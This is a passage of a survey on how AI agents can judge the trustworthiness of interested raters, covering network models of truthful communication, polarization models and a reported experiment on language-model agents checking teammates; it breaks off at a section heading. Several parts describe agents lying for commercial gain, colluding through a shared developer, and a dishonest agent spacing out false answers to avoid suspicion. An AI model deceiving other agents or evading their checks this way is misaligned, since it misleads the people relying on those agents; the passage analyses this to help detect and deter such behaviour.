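Robertson and Koyejo's guarantee does not cover agents that share a source of randomness, and they acknowledge that agents can defeat the method by adding shared but unhelpful content. For example, C's group could put the same irrelevant detail in every review of D. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) models a critic that compares repeated outputs of one worker, and warns that the information these outputs share may differ from information about the task. A similar problem can arise when two raters run on the same model with the same instructions.

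These experiments show that scores based on prediction can expose some deceptive answers without a trusted judge. But the models answered questions or described documents; they didn't rate competitors for money. The experiments also didn't test whether a model favours agents built on that same model.

### When an interested rater is still worth hearing

A rating from an agent with a stake in the result can still be informative if the research agent knows which way the rater is biased, the raters are independent, someone checks some of the ratings, and the expected penalty for lying is larger than the gain.

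The first condition matters because a known bias can be corrected. Jurca and Faltings compared agents that always report the opposite of what they saw, always complain, or report at random. If half the raters reverse the truth, every agent scores 0.5 and the ratings are useless. If half always complain, an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 0.4 and one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time scores 0.15. Both scores are too low, but the order is right, and a router given the share of complainers could double the scores to recover the true rates.

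Suppose E is D's rival and complains about half of D's successes. E's praise is still as informative as an honest rater's, since it is 2.7 times as likely if D is good as if D is bad, but its complaints are only 1.4 times as likely if D is bad as if D is good. If E were instead D's ally and hid half of D's failures, its complaints would be as informative as an honest rater's and its praise only weakly informative. If the research agent can't tell whether E is a rival or an ally, praise is 1.6 times as likely for a good agent as for a bad one, and a complaint is 1.7 times as likely for a bad agent as for a good one. Requiring raters to disclose their commercial ties would therefore make their ratings more useful even if none of them became more honest.

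How much the research agent learns from several ratings depends on whether the raters are independent. If a complaint is 3.5 times as likely for a bad agent as for a good one, two independent complaints are about 12 times as likely. If one developer controls both raters, the second complaint adds no evidence.

Direct checks help measure a rater's bias and show whether raters are making the same mistakes. If a laboratory tested 40 of D's answers that E had criticised and found 20 correct, the research agent could estimate how far to discount E's next complaint. But E might be honest about small purchases and lie about a large one, so the checks should concentrate on ratings that could influence large purchases.

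The penalty also has to grow with the gain from lying. A $250 deposit and a 5 per cent chance of a check can deter a lie worth $10. If a rating could win its author a $5,000 contract, the same rate of checking would require a deposit of $125,000. Checking every such rating would reduce the required deposit to $6,250.

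## Which agents will form groups that share information truthfully?

Deposits and checks deter lying, but someone has to pay for them. Agents could avoid some of that expense by sharing data only with partners that gain nothing by lying to them. *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs* (Pin, 2026) shows which groups would form for this reason if agents chose their own partners.

Suppose several hospitals use the same model of battery, and each must decide when to replace its batteries. Each hospital uses an agent built by a different developer. The right time to replace the batteries is θ years after the manufacturer's recommended date. Nobody knows θ, but each agent has records that give a noisy estimate of it, called its *signal*. Each hospital also wants to replace its batteries at about the same time as its partners, because they share a maintenance contractor.

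In Pin's model, agents first form links, which need the consent of both sides. Each agent then sees its signal, sends a private message along each link and acts. Agent i's payoff is

−(aᵢ − θ)² − (γ/dᵢ) Σ(aᵢ − aⱼ)² − c(dᵢ),

where aᵢ is its action, dᵢ is its number of partners, the sum runs over those partners, γ is the importance of coordination and c(dᵢ) is the cost of its links. A signal's *precision* is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so records on four times as many batteries give four times the precision. All the agents have the same ideal date, unlike C with its commission. Any lies in this model therefore come from differences in what the agents know.

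### Why an agent at the end of a line exaggerates

Suppose agent 2 has links to agents 1 and 3, which have no link to each other. Before anyone looks at the records, θ has a mean of 0 and a precision of 1. Each signal also has a precision of 1, and γ is 1. If everyone reported honestly, agent 2 would know all three signals, and its best estimate of θ would be (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/4. But its action would be

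a₂ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃.

Agent 2 gives x₁ a weight of only 0.2 because agent 3 hasn't seen x₁, and agent 2 wants to stay close to agent 3. Agent 1 can make up the missing weight by exaggerating. If it reports m instead of x₁ and then acts as well as it can, its expected loss before link costs is

0.3875 + 0.02(m − 1.25x₁)².

The best report is therefore 5/4 of the true signal. An agent whose records indicate 0.8 years would report 1 year. Agent 2 multiplies this report by 0.2, so x₁ gets a weight of one quarter.

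Agent 2 could expect this and divide the report by 1.25, but agent 1 would then exaggerate more, just as C did when the hospital corrected for its commission. However, agent 1 gains only x₁²/800 from the lie, which averages less than 1 per cent of its expected loss. When x₁ is 1, a penalty of 0.01 per unit of exaggeration would keep agent 1 honest.

### Why agents in a clique report honestly

If agents 1 and 3 also form a link, the three become a *clique*, a group in which every member is linked to every other. When all three report honestly, they know the same three signals and choose the same action, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/4. Agent 1 expects its partners to do what it would do in their place, so a lie can only move them away from that. If it told both partners 1.25x₁, their actions would shift by x₁/16, and agent 1 would lose x₁²/512 even if it then chose the best action for itself.

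Pin proves that truthful reporting is an equilibrium in a clique of any size, whatever the members' precisions. The proof covers lies to one member as well as lies to all. It doesn't show that honesty is possible only in cliques. A clique doesn't guarantee honesty, because every network also has a babbling equilibrium, in which everyone ignores messages. Members therefore still have to expect honesty from one another.

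### How precise agents shut out the others

The members of an honest clique have no coordination losses. Each member's expected payoff is −1/(1 + S) minus the cost of its links, where S is the sum of the members' precisions and the 1 is the precision of the prior belief.

Suppose four agents have precisions of 4, 3, 1 and 1, and each link costs each of its two ends 0.02. The most precise agent's payoff would be −0.200 alone, −0.145 with the agent of precision 3, −0.151 if one of the weaker agents joined them, and −0.160 in a group of all four. The third member would reduce the expected squared error by only 0.014, which is less than the cost of the link, so the two most precise agents form a group without the others. The two weaker agents then pair with each other, which raises each one's payoff from −0.500 to −0.353.

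| Grouping | Precision 4 | Precision 3 | First agent of precision 1 | Second agent of precision 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {4, 3} and {1, 1} | −0.145 | −0.145 | −0.353 | −0.353 | −1.00 |
| {4, 1} and {3, 1} | −0.187 | −0.220 | −0.187 | −0.220 | −0.81 |
| All four together | −0.160 | −0.160 | −0.160 | −0.160 | −0.64 |

Only the first grouping is stable in Pin's sense, meaning that no set of agents could leave and form its own network so that at least one of them gained and none lost. Pin shows that agents generally sort themselves this way, with the most precise in one club, the next most precise in another, and so on. This sorting wastes information, because a precise signal helps the least informed agents most. Mixed pairs would achieve a better total with the same number of links, and a single group would do better still.

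Lowering the cost of a link may not help the weakest agent. At 0.012 per link, the two precise agents would admit one of the weaker agents and leave the other alone with a payoff of −0.500. All four would form one group only if a link cost less than about 0.011.

Pin's definition of stability also excludes payments between agents. If each weaker agent could pay one of the precise agents 0.03 to join a single group, the precise agents would get −0.13 each and the weaker ones −0.19, so all four would be better off than in the separate clubs. Agents that buy and sell data can already make such payments, so they may waste less information than agents in the model.

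### When the agents want different things

The hospitals might have different ideal dates. A hospital short of money might want to replace its batteries a few months late, and a cautious one a few months early. *Strategic Communication Networks* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2009) includes a bias of this kind for each agent. In its model, each agent's information adds one of two amounts to θ, and every agent wants to coordinate with all the others, including those to which it sends no information.

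An agent can be honest with a set of receivers only if its bias is close enough to the average bias of every subset of them, because it could choose to lie to any subset. In one example with four agents, coordination counts for half of the payoff. If the units are months, each agent's information can change θ by about 5.1 months. The table gives the largest difference in bias that still allows honesty.

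| Receivers informed | From any one receiver | From the average of any two | From the average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | – | – |
| 2 | 3.75 months | 3 months | – |
| 3 | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |

An agent with no bias can be honest with three others whose biases are −4.1, 3.8 and 4.1 months, but not with any one or two of them alone. It has less to gain from lying to some of them when it tells the rest the truth, because the actions of those it misled would no longer match the others' actions. Hagenbach and Koessler call this the mutual discipline of coordination.

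A new receiver can also make honesty impossible. If the other agents have biases of 2.2, 3.2 and 3.7 months, the unbiased agent can be honest with the first two, or with the first and the third. It can't be honest with all three, because their average bias is just over 3 months. The research agent may lose an honest source when that source takes on another client, even if the source's motives haven't changed.

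Agents outside an exchange can lose from it too. Hagenbach and Koessler find that when one more agent learns a signal, total welfare rises, but the agents that still don't know it become worse off. They have to coordinate with actions that depend on information they lack.

### How other informants weaken honesty

*Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) reaches a different condition because its agents hold evidence on the same question. Suppose θ is now the battery's failure rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and each agent has tested one battery. Each hospital keeps a stock of spares that depends on θ and its own bias, and also cares how many spares every other hospital keeps.

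An agent that knows of l failures in k tests estimates the failure rate as (l + 1)/(k + 2), the same formula as the Beta rating. If receiver j has kⱼ honest informants and its own test, one false result changes its estimate by 1/(kⱼ + 3). The sender gains from a lie if this moves the receiver closer to what the sender wants, so honesty requires

|bᵢ − bⱼ| ≤ 1/(2(kⱼ + 3)).

A well-informed receiver barely reacts to one more report, so a sender can lie to move it slightly in the direction the sender prefers, with no risk of moving it too far. This limits how many honest informants a receiver can have. If its bias differs from theirs by 0.125, it can have only one, and if the difference is 0.05, it can have seven. Seven informants reduce its typical error to 0.13, from 0.24 with its own test alone. Asking an eighth agent with the same bias wouldn't help, because the eight couldn't all be honest.

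This makes large groups hard for outsiders to inform. Suppose one group has seven members and another has three, everyone in a group has the same bias, and the two groups' biases differ by 0.05. Each member of the small group has two honest informants inside it and can have up to five from outside. Each member of the large group has six inside it and can have only one from outside. If the large group had eight members, no outsider could be honest with any of them.

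Honest reports also do more good when they are spread across different receivers. Galeotti and colleagues give a five-agent example in which three honest messages, each sent to a different agent, leave everyone better off than four honest messages sent to the same agent.

The research agent can decide which of the two conditions to check by looking at what its sources know. If they all have failure counts for the same battery, it should check how many informants it already has. If their contributions add up, as when one source knows about storage temperature and another about charging, that number matters less, and the agent should check whom else each source informs.

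### Making rivals answer in front of their allies

An agent can also become more honest when it has to give allies and rivals the same answer. Suppose there are two groups of five agents. With private messages, Galeotti and colleagues' condition allows complete honesty only if the groups' biases differ by no more than 0.042. If every message goes to all the other agents, the limit rises to 0.075, because a lie that misled the rival group would also mislead the sender's own group.

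Smaller audiences can support honesty across larger differences. If each agent sends one message to its four allies and a single rival, and each rival hears from a different agent, honesty is possible up to a difference of 0.31. Private messages from the same number of informants would allow only 0.0625. But this works only if the sender cannot privately tell its allies which public reports are false. Agents that share a developer usually can, so the research agent shouldn't expect a public answer from C to be honest just because C's other agents can read it.

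### Hubs, shared boards and bridges

*Who Says What* (Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares a complete network with a star, in which the outer agents exchange messages only with a central agent. A star with three agents is the same network as Pin's line. In this model, too, the outer agents exaggerate even when everyone has the same bias, although each agent's signal is now a separate part of θ. On a scale from 0 to 1, an outer agent with a signal of 0.6 would like the centre to believe 0.67. The paper's equations imply that, whatever messages an outer agent uses, its reports can't distinguish among signals below about 0.39 or among those above about 0.61.

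In the complete network, every message is public. If all the agents have the same bias, there is then no limit to how precise their reports can be. Otherwise, with three agents, the number R of different messages that one agent can credibly send has to satisfy

R(R − 1) < 4/(3|D|),

where D adds up the differences between its bias and the other two. If both of the others are 0.05 below the sender, D is 0.1 and the sender can use four messages. If one is 0.05 below and the other 0.05 above, the differences cancel and the limit disappears. An agent with moderate interests can therefore be an especially good public source.

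A service that collects private reports from many agents and acts on them is the centre of a star. If the agents also wanted to coordinate with the service, they would have a reason to exaggerate even if their interests didn't conflict with anyone's. A shared board that shows every report to every member would give them all the same information, as in a clique, without the 190 pairwise links that 20 agents would otherwise need. But each hospital would have to show its records to every member, including those that work for competitors.

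Truthful sharing is harder to sustain between groups than within them. Suppose one agent from the {4, 3} club formed a link with one from {1, 1}. Those two would then know things that their other partners didn't, and the same kind of difference gave agent 1 a reason to exaggerate in the line. Merging the clubs completely would solve this, but it would take four new links at a total cost of 0.16. A single link has a lower cost, but the research agent should place less trust in information that comes through it.

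Verifiable evidence changes which links work best. In *Persuasion in Networks*, Squintani (2024) models strategic disclosure by agents who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. The best network in this model is a line ordered by the agents' preferences, which is also stable when agents form or cut links in pairs. An earlier version of Hagenbach and Koessler's paper likewise reports that certifiable information can improve communication. If D could pass on test results signed by a laboratory, the research agent could use a chain of neighbours instead of joining D's group, though it would still have to consider whether D had left out the bad results.

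### Where AI agents may not fit the models

Pin assumes that everyone knows how precise each agent's signal is, but in practice ratings are supposed to establish this. If a club admits agents by their claimed precision, an agent with poor records has an incentive to overstate it. The club would need test questions or a reliable outside rating to choose its members, so it still needs the methods in the earlier sections.

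The model also assumes that signals have independent errors. Two agents of precision 1 reduce the expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.33 by sharing their signals. If they made identical errors, perhaps because they run on the same language model or belong to the same developer, sharing would not reduce the expected squared error.

The assumption that agents want to coordinate fits competitors least well. The clique proof works because an agent loses when its partners act differently from it. That may be true of two hospitals with the same contractor, but it probably isn't true of two battery sellers. If D gains customers whenever C misjudges the market, D has a reason to mislead C even when they share all their other information. Competing sellers in a clique would need some other reason to be honest, such as a joint contract or the risk of losing access to everyone's data.

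Pin also assumes that each new link costs an agent at least as much as the one before. If AI agents share a common protocol, though, the twentieth link may cost less than the first, which would favour larger groups. But each new member raises the risk of a leak, so a developer with valuable records may still prefer a small group.

The agents in these models report strategically and expect others to do the same. A language-model agent may not notice a gain as small as the one in Pin's line, and it may take other agents' reports at face value. Bhowmik and colleagues examine a receiver that takes reports at face value and a sender that faces a penalty g for each unit by which it misreports. The sender tells the truth if an honest report would leave its own action within g/(2σw) of the action it expects from the receiver, where σ is the weight on coordination and w is how far the receiver's action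 moves per unit change in the report. If the receiver reacts twice as strongly, the penalty has to be twice as large to keep the sender honest.

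## Does trusting those who agree with you split a network into factions?

A research agent often can't penalise a false report or check it soon, but it can compare the source's beliefs with its own. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) gives the example of a paediatrician who says that cow's milk has no nutrition. A parent then has good reason to doubt whatever data the paediatrician offers next.

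### When agreement is a fair test

Suppose the research agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with it on 74 per cent of questions, and a source that guesses will agree on 50 per cent. So over enough questions, the agent can tell the good source from the guesser by how often each agrees with it.

This test works only if the research agent is right more than half the time. If it were right just 40 per cent of the time, it would agree with the good source on 42 per cent of questions and with the guesser on 50 per cent, so it would prefer the guesser. The test also fails if the source runs on the same language model and shares the research agent's errors.

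Agreement is safest as a test of trustworthiness when it is measured on questions other than the one at issue. If the research agent trusts D less because D gave a figure of 5 per cent, and then ignores the figure because it trusts D less, it can't learn from D that 5 per cent was right.

### One honest report and two sceptics

O'Connor and Weatherall built a model of a community in which everyone judges sources by agreement. Suppose that several hospitals' agents each choose between two ways of reviving a dead battery. Everyone knows that the old repair works half the time. The new one works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. The true figure is 60, but no agent knows that. Each agent starts with a random belief, between 0 and 1, that the new repair is better. In every round:

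1. Agents with a belief of at least 0.5 try the new repair a fixed number of times, and the rest use the old one.
2. Each agent truthfully tells all the others its results.
3. Each agent updates its belief on all the results, but discounts those from agents whose beliefs differ from its own.

Results from the old repair teach nobody anything, because its success rate is already known.

For the third step, the model uses *Jeffrey's rule*, a way of updating on evidence that may not be real. Let H be the hypothesis that the new repair is better, E the reported result, and q the listener's confidence that E really happened. Then

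new P(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E).

O'Connor and Weatherall set

q = 1 − min(1, md) × (1 − P(E)),

where d is the difference between the two agents' beliefs, P(E) is how likely the listener thought the result was beforehand, and m is a multiplier for mistrust. As long as md is no more than 1, the two formulas combine into a simpler one:

new P(H) = (1 − md) × P(H | E) + md × P(H).

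The listener moves only part of the way from its old belief to the belief that full trust would have given it, and it doesn't move at all once md reaches 1. With m = 2, that happens at a distance of d = 0.5.

If m = 2 and an agent with a belief of 0.6 revives seven batteries out of ten with the new repair, its belief rises to 0.88, because it trusts its own results completely. A sceptic with a belief of 0.3 would rise to 0.68 if it fully trusted the report. But the distance between their starting beliefs is 0.3, so md is 0.6, and the sceptic's new belief is 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.45. It keeps using the old repair, and the gap between their beliefs has grown from 0.30 to 0.43. The sceptic can still change its mind slowly. If the first agent revives six out of ten in each of the next three rounds, the sceptic's belief rises just above 0.5 and it starts trying the new repair itself.

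After one round, a sceptic that started at 0.2 has moved only to 0.27, whereas full trust would have taken it to 0.56. It is now 0.61 away from the first agent, so it ignores everything that agent reports. It also gathers no evidence of its own, because it uses only the old repair. Further successes make the first agent more confident and widen the gap. Only a third agent with a belief between theirs could still influence the sceptic.

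### How often the community splits

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents. They varied the better option's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8, the number of tests per round from 1 to 100, and m from 0 to 3, with 1,000 runs for each combination. Across all settings, half the runs ended in stable polarization, 40 per cent in agreement on the better option and 10 per cent in agreement on the worse one. They warn against taking these shares too seriously, since the shares depend on which settings are included. They also count a run as polarized if a single agent holds out against the rest.

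Without mistrust (m = 0), every run ended in agreement, usually on the better option. At m = 1, every run still ended in agreement but took two or three times as long on average. Permanent splits become possible just above m = 1. At m = 1.1, for example, an agent with a belief of 0.04 ignores one with a belief of 0.99. As m rises further, splits become more common and a larger share of agents end up with the false belief. Splits are rarer when one option is clearly better, but nearly every run still splits when mistrust is strong enough.

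No agent in this model lies, withholds a result or wants a different outcome from the others, and every agent hears every result. The agents split only because of how they discount honest evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest this may explain the long dispute over chronic Lyme disease, where doctors on both sides read the same studies and want to help patients but dismiss each other's evidence.

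They also tried a harsher rule, under which an agent treats a report from a distant source as evidence for the opposite. The sceptic at 0.27 would drop to 0.23 after hearing of another seven successes. Communities split slightly more often, and more agents usually ended up wrong. Subjective logic's discounting rule avoids this particular harm.

Other formulas for q gave similar results as long as a source's influence fell to zero at some distance. If some influence always remains, the split isn't permanent, but it may last so long that this makes no practical difference.

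### Disagreement that spreads to other subjects

In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor extend the model to several questions. Their agents again gather and share evidence, but they mistrust evidence from agents whose beliefs across the whole set of questions differ from their own. The agents split into factions whose members agree on every question, so an agent's view on one question predicts its view on an unrelated one.

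For example, suppose agents hold beliefs about a battery repair and a currency forecast, measure the straight-line distance between their pairs of beliefs, and use m = 2. Agent P's beliefs are 0.9 and 0.9, and agent Q's are 0.9 and 0.1. They agree about the repair, but the distance between them is 0.8, so each ignores the other's evidence on both subjects. A third agent with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.42 away from P and 0.58 away from Q, so it gives P's evidence a little weight and ignores Q's. If P's evidence favours both the repair and the forecast, the third agent moves towards P's view of each.

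Separate trust scores for each subject would prevent this, but the research agent could no longer do what the paediatrician example illustrates, which is to treat an absurd claim about one subject as a reason to doubt the source on others.

### Factions without mistrust

Agents can also form factions while trusting one another completely. *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) shows this for ideally rational agents who see the same evidence but start with different beliefs about how one question bears on another. Suppose the hospital's agent and E's agent both learn that customers return many of C's batteries. If one believes that customers return only dead batteries and the other believes that they return any battery with a scratched case, their opinions of the battery will diverge. The existence of two camps in a network therefore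 doesn't by itself show that its members ignore each other.

Unequal access to evidence has a similar effect. In *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023), agents pass on individual arguments, and their final beliefs may stay scattered if the discussion ends before they all have the same evidence. The forum post *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”* starts from the expectation that honest people who can all talk to one another should converge, and treats persistent disagreement as a puzzle. A reader of the post points out that agents also restrict access to evidence to profit from knowing more than others. Companies that sell data do this routinely, so rival developers' agents may stay divided even if none of them discounts the others' evidence.

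*Polarization is not standard Bayesian* argues that rational models like these don't capture how people's beliefs often shift in directions they could have predicted. A standard Bayesian can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have updated. So if a research agent can foresee that a month of listening only to C's partners will improve its opinion of C's battery, it should discount what they tell it.

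### Trust that follows results

A different approach raises trust when advice turns out well. *Personalised and Dynamic Trust in Social Networks* (Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer, 2009) does this for recommender systems, which suggest products such as books or films. An agent compares its own rating of an item, +1 or −1, with its neighbour's. The new trust is 0.75 times the old trust, plus 0.25 if the ratings match or minus 0.25 if they don't, and it always stays between 0 and 1. Trust in a neighbour whose ratings always match rises from 0 to 0.76 after five ratings and 0.94 after ten.

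The agent also uses its neighbours' trust in others, at a discount for each further step. (With their recommended discount, this ranks the others just as EigenTrust would with a = 0.2 if the agent were its own only pre-trusted member.)

Walter and colleagues simulated 500 agents, each with one of two opposite sets of tastes and no initial trust in the others. Trust between agents with the same tastes rose to nearly 1 in almost all settings, while agents with opposite tastes never came to trust each other. This divides the network as thoroughly as polarization does, but every agent benefits because neither set of tastes is wrong and each agent gains by listening only to those who share its own.

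Whether the method would help the research agent depends on where the agent's own ratings come from. If they record how many batteries actually failed in the hospital's hot plant rooms, the agent will learn to trust suppliers whose records come from hot rooms. A hospital with cool rooms will learn to trust different suppliers, and both hospitals will be right. But if the research agent rates answers by how plausible they look, the same formula will lead it to trust sources that share its beliefs, so it will again be judging sources by agreement. The simulation also assumes that agents report their ratings faithfully.

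Personal scores are useful only where users really differ. Walter and colleagues tested such scores on 29,478 users of Epinions, a consumer review site, and found that a plain average of everyone's ratings predicted a user's rating better. They attribute this to how similar the ratings were, with about three-quarters at four or five stars.

### Links formed by habit

Rewards can build lasting links even when every partner is equally good. *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (Skyrms and Pemantle, 2000) describes ten agents who each visit one other agent per round. An agent chooses each partner with a probability proportional to a weight, which starts at 1 for every partner and rises by 1 after each visit to that partner. All visits are equally rewarding, but early chance choices make repeat visits more likely, so each agent settles into a fixed and usually lopsided pattern. On average,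 an agent ends up making 31 per cent of its visits to its favourite, compared with 11 per cent if it spread them evenly.

The weight counts total rewards, so it grows with the number of visits as well as the partner's quality. A router that ranked suppliers by their number of good answers would make the same mistake. The Beta formula is less vulnerable because it uses the proportion of good answers.

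Forgetting makes the habits stronger. In *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms let each agent choose two partners at a time and reduced all weights by a fraction x every round. Every partner was again equally rewarding. They ran the model 1,000 times for each of several values of x, with six agents and up to a million rounds where necessary.

| Fraction x forgotten per round | Runs that split into two closed groups of three |
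|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 994 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0 |

Pemantle and Skyrms proved that a population of six or more will eventually break up into cliques of three, four or five whatever the rate of forgetting, but that the wait grows exponentially as the rate gets smaller. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of 0.1, so a router that used it with this learning rule would probably not run long enough for the split to happen.

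When partners do differ, the same learning can sort them usefully. Suppose some agents contribute their full records to three-agent studies, which are worth 4 to each of them if all three do so and nothing otherwise. Other agents contribute little and get 3 whatever their partners do. This is the stag hunt, a standard game about the risks of cooperation. In Pemantle and Skyrms's simulations with six agents of each kind, the contributors had almost stopped approaching the others within 25 rounds at x = 0.5. A study with the wrong partner earned them nothing, so they could learn whom to avoid without judging anyone's beliefs.

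The other agents sorted themselves less reliably. At x = 0.5, in 384 of 1,000 runs, at least one of them was still approaching contributors after 10,000 rounds, even though the contributors never sought it out. This never happened with slower forgetting, at x = 0.1, which gives agents time to learn which partners are good before their habits become fixed. A theorem in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* shows that each kind eventually chooses only its own if agents forget nothing and choose partners one at a time.

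### Sharing conclusions as well as figures

What agents tell each other also affects whether they split into factions. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) studies "pluralist" agents, which keep a separate set of predictions for each of two rival theories and a measure of how strongly the evidence supports each theory. A "monist" agent has only one set of estimates.

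One simulation modelled the eighteenth-century dispute over burning. One theory held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so the solid should lose mass. The rival theory held that burning takes up oxygen, so the solid can gain mass. Eight agents observed only how much gas the burning material absorbed, and eight observed only the change in mass. The oxygen theory was true throughout the simulation. When the two groups shared what each theory predicted but kept their support for the theories private, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers came to favour oxygen. When they also shared their support, both groups favoured oxygen.

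In a second simulation, the evidence shifted from favouring phlogiston to favouring oxygen, but 20 of the 24 agents received only weak signs of the shift. Those 20 switched to oxygen within the simulated period only if the agents shared their support for the theories. Sharing predictions alone made them change more slowly than sharing nothing.

This suggests that the research agent should ask D for the failure rate and also which explanation of the failures its records support, and how strongly. But a conclusion is harder to check than a figure, and a group could use many agents to repeat the same conclusion. Hallgren and colleagues assume honest agents and fix in advance how much each listens to the others. Their results don't show whether a shared conclusion would influence an agent that mistrusts anyone who disagrees with it.

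### Telling a biased source from an honest dissenter

Agents are sometimes right to stop listening to a source. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, set up by cigarette companies in 1954, which selectively published misleading results about smoking. They also describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which one biased agent keeps reporting inflated results for the worse option. The honest agents did significantly better when they could give less weight to sources whose evidence looked improbable to them, although the biased agent still influenced some of them.

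The research agent faces the same choice with D. Ignoring D protects the hospital if D is exaggerating to sell a competing battery, but loses the most valuable evidence available if D is honest and has better records than anyone else. The agent can't tell which is true from the disagreement alone, so it needs other signals.

The direction of a source's past errors can help distinguish a biased source from an honest one with unusual records. Suppose agent C earns a commission on some batteries, and later checks find ten errors in its answers, nine of which favour those batteries. If each error were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would favour those batteries only about once in 93 cases. An honest source with unusual records may also err in one direction, but that direction shouldn't depend on its commissions.

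O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that agents could become wary of sources whose evidence persistently differs from most others'. This test doesn't depend on the listener's own beliefs, so it needn't cause polarization. It still requires independent sources, and it would make the suppliers with records from hot rooms look suspicious. The research agent should therefore compare only reports on the same batch of batteries under the same conditions, as when it cross-checks B and C.

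An agent could also give each source some minimum influence, such as a tenth of its full influence. The sceptic that started at 0.2 would then switch to the new repair after at most nine reports of seven successes in ten. But a liar could cause the same switch with nine invented reports.

A small trial of its own would protect the sceptic better. At a belief of 0.2, it expects the new repair to work 44 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the old one, so it would expect ten trials to revive an average of 0.6 fewer batteries. Since it fully trusts its own results, regular trials would eventually lead it to the truth whatever anyone else reported. The permanent splits in O'Connor and Weatherall's model depend on sceptics never trying the option they doubt.

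When a trial takes two years, the two sides could turn to a neutral party, as O'Connor and Weatherall recommend for the Lyme dispute. Their formula suggests this would help moderates most. With m = 2, a laboratory with a belief of 0.5 would have 54 per cent of its full influence on the sceptic at 0.27, but only 2 per cent on one at 0.01. Its belief would also move further from one side's as its results came in. The developers should therefore agree on the laboratory, and on how much weight to give its findings, before it reports any.

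## How do language-model agents trust and rate one another in experiments?

The agents in the polarization models discount a source by a fixed formula. A language-model agent reads a record of past dealings and writes a decision, so unless someone gives it a formula, researchers have to measure how it trusts. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) does this by counting how often agents pay to check a teammate's work.

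### Trust as the checks an agent skips

In Chen's game, four agents must escape a room. Each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes when one agent volunteers the full password. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer, or pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Survivors keep their remaining coins if the team escapes.

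Three agents run on the model under test, and the fourth is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a schedule. The others can infer that it is wrong only when two agents' answers to its puzzle conflict or when a volunteer dies.

A cautious model would check often no matter who its teammates were. Chen therefore compares each model with a version of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games. If the model with memory checks less than the one without after a run of games with reliable teammates, Chen counts the difference as trust.

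The table gives the team's checks per game for six models, and the share of them aimed at the scripted teammate.

| Model | Checks without memory | Checks with a reliable teammate | Checks after it fails in game 1 | Share aimed at it without memory | Share aimed at it after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
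| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

The four larger models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent when the teammate was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4 mini checked somewhat less, but Chen reports this drop as statistically significant in the main results and as not significant in the appendix.

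Most of the reduction was in checks on agents running the same model, rather than on the scripted teammate. Multiplying each model's checks by the share aimed at the scripted teammate gives a rough count of the checks on it. For Opus, this count fell from about 1.2 to 0.2 per game, which is 29 per cent of the total reduction. For GPT-5.1, the scripted teammate accounted for only 6 per cent of the reduction. The experiment therefore mostly measures how far copies of a model come to rely on one another.

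### How trust broke and recovered

When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus's checks rose from 1.3 to 2.5 per game and Sonnet's from 2.2 to 2.9. A failure in the first game had more varied effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as much as its memoryless version did, while Opus and GPT-5.1 settled between their trusting and memoryless levels of checking. Chen describes this intermediate level as the general pattern, but Sonnet checked as much as it did when the teammate never failed.

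The models also differed in whom they checked. GPT-5.1 singled out the culprit, checking it nearly three times as often as it would have checked a stranger while making fewer than half as many checks overall. After a single early failure, Opus spread its extra checks over the whole team, including honest teammates.

Trust recovered more slowly than it had first grown, and the recovery depended on how the failures were spaced. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the teammate when it failed in games 1 and 2, and 24 per cent when it failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. The spacing affected whom these models checked but barely changed the total number of checks.

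A Beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would rank the two histories in the opposite order. After 11 games, it would be about 0.80 with the early pair of failures and 0.79 with the spread-out ones, because the failure in game 5 is more recent. Chen suggests that the models keep their history as a compressed story, in which two failures in a row count as "unreliable" but two separate ones don't. If so, C could attract less suspicion by spacing out its false answers.

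Some models checked a teammate less after its failures if it had a good record beforehand, while others checked it more. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 per cent of its checks at a teammate that had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 55 per cent at one that had failed in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite, aiming more of their checks at the teammate that had performed well before failing.

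### Why the constant checker did worst

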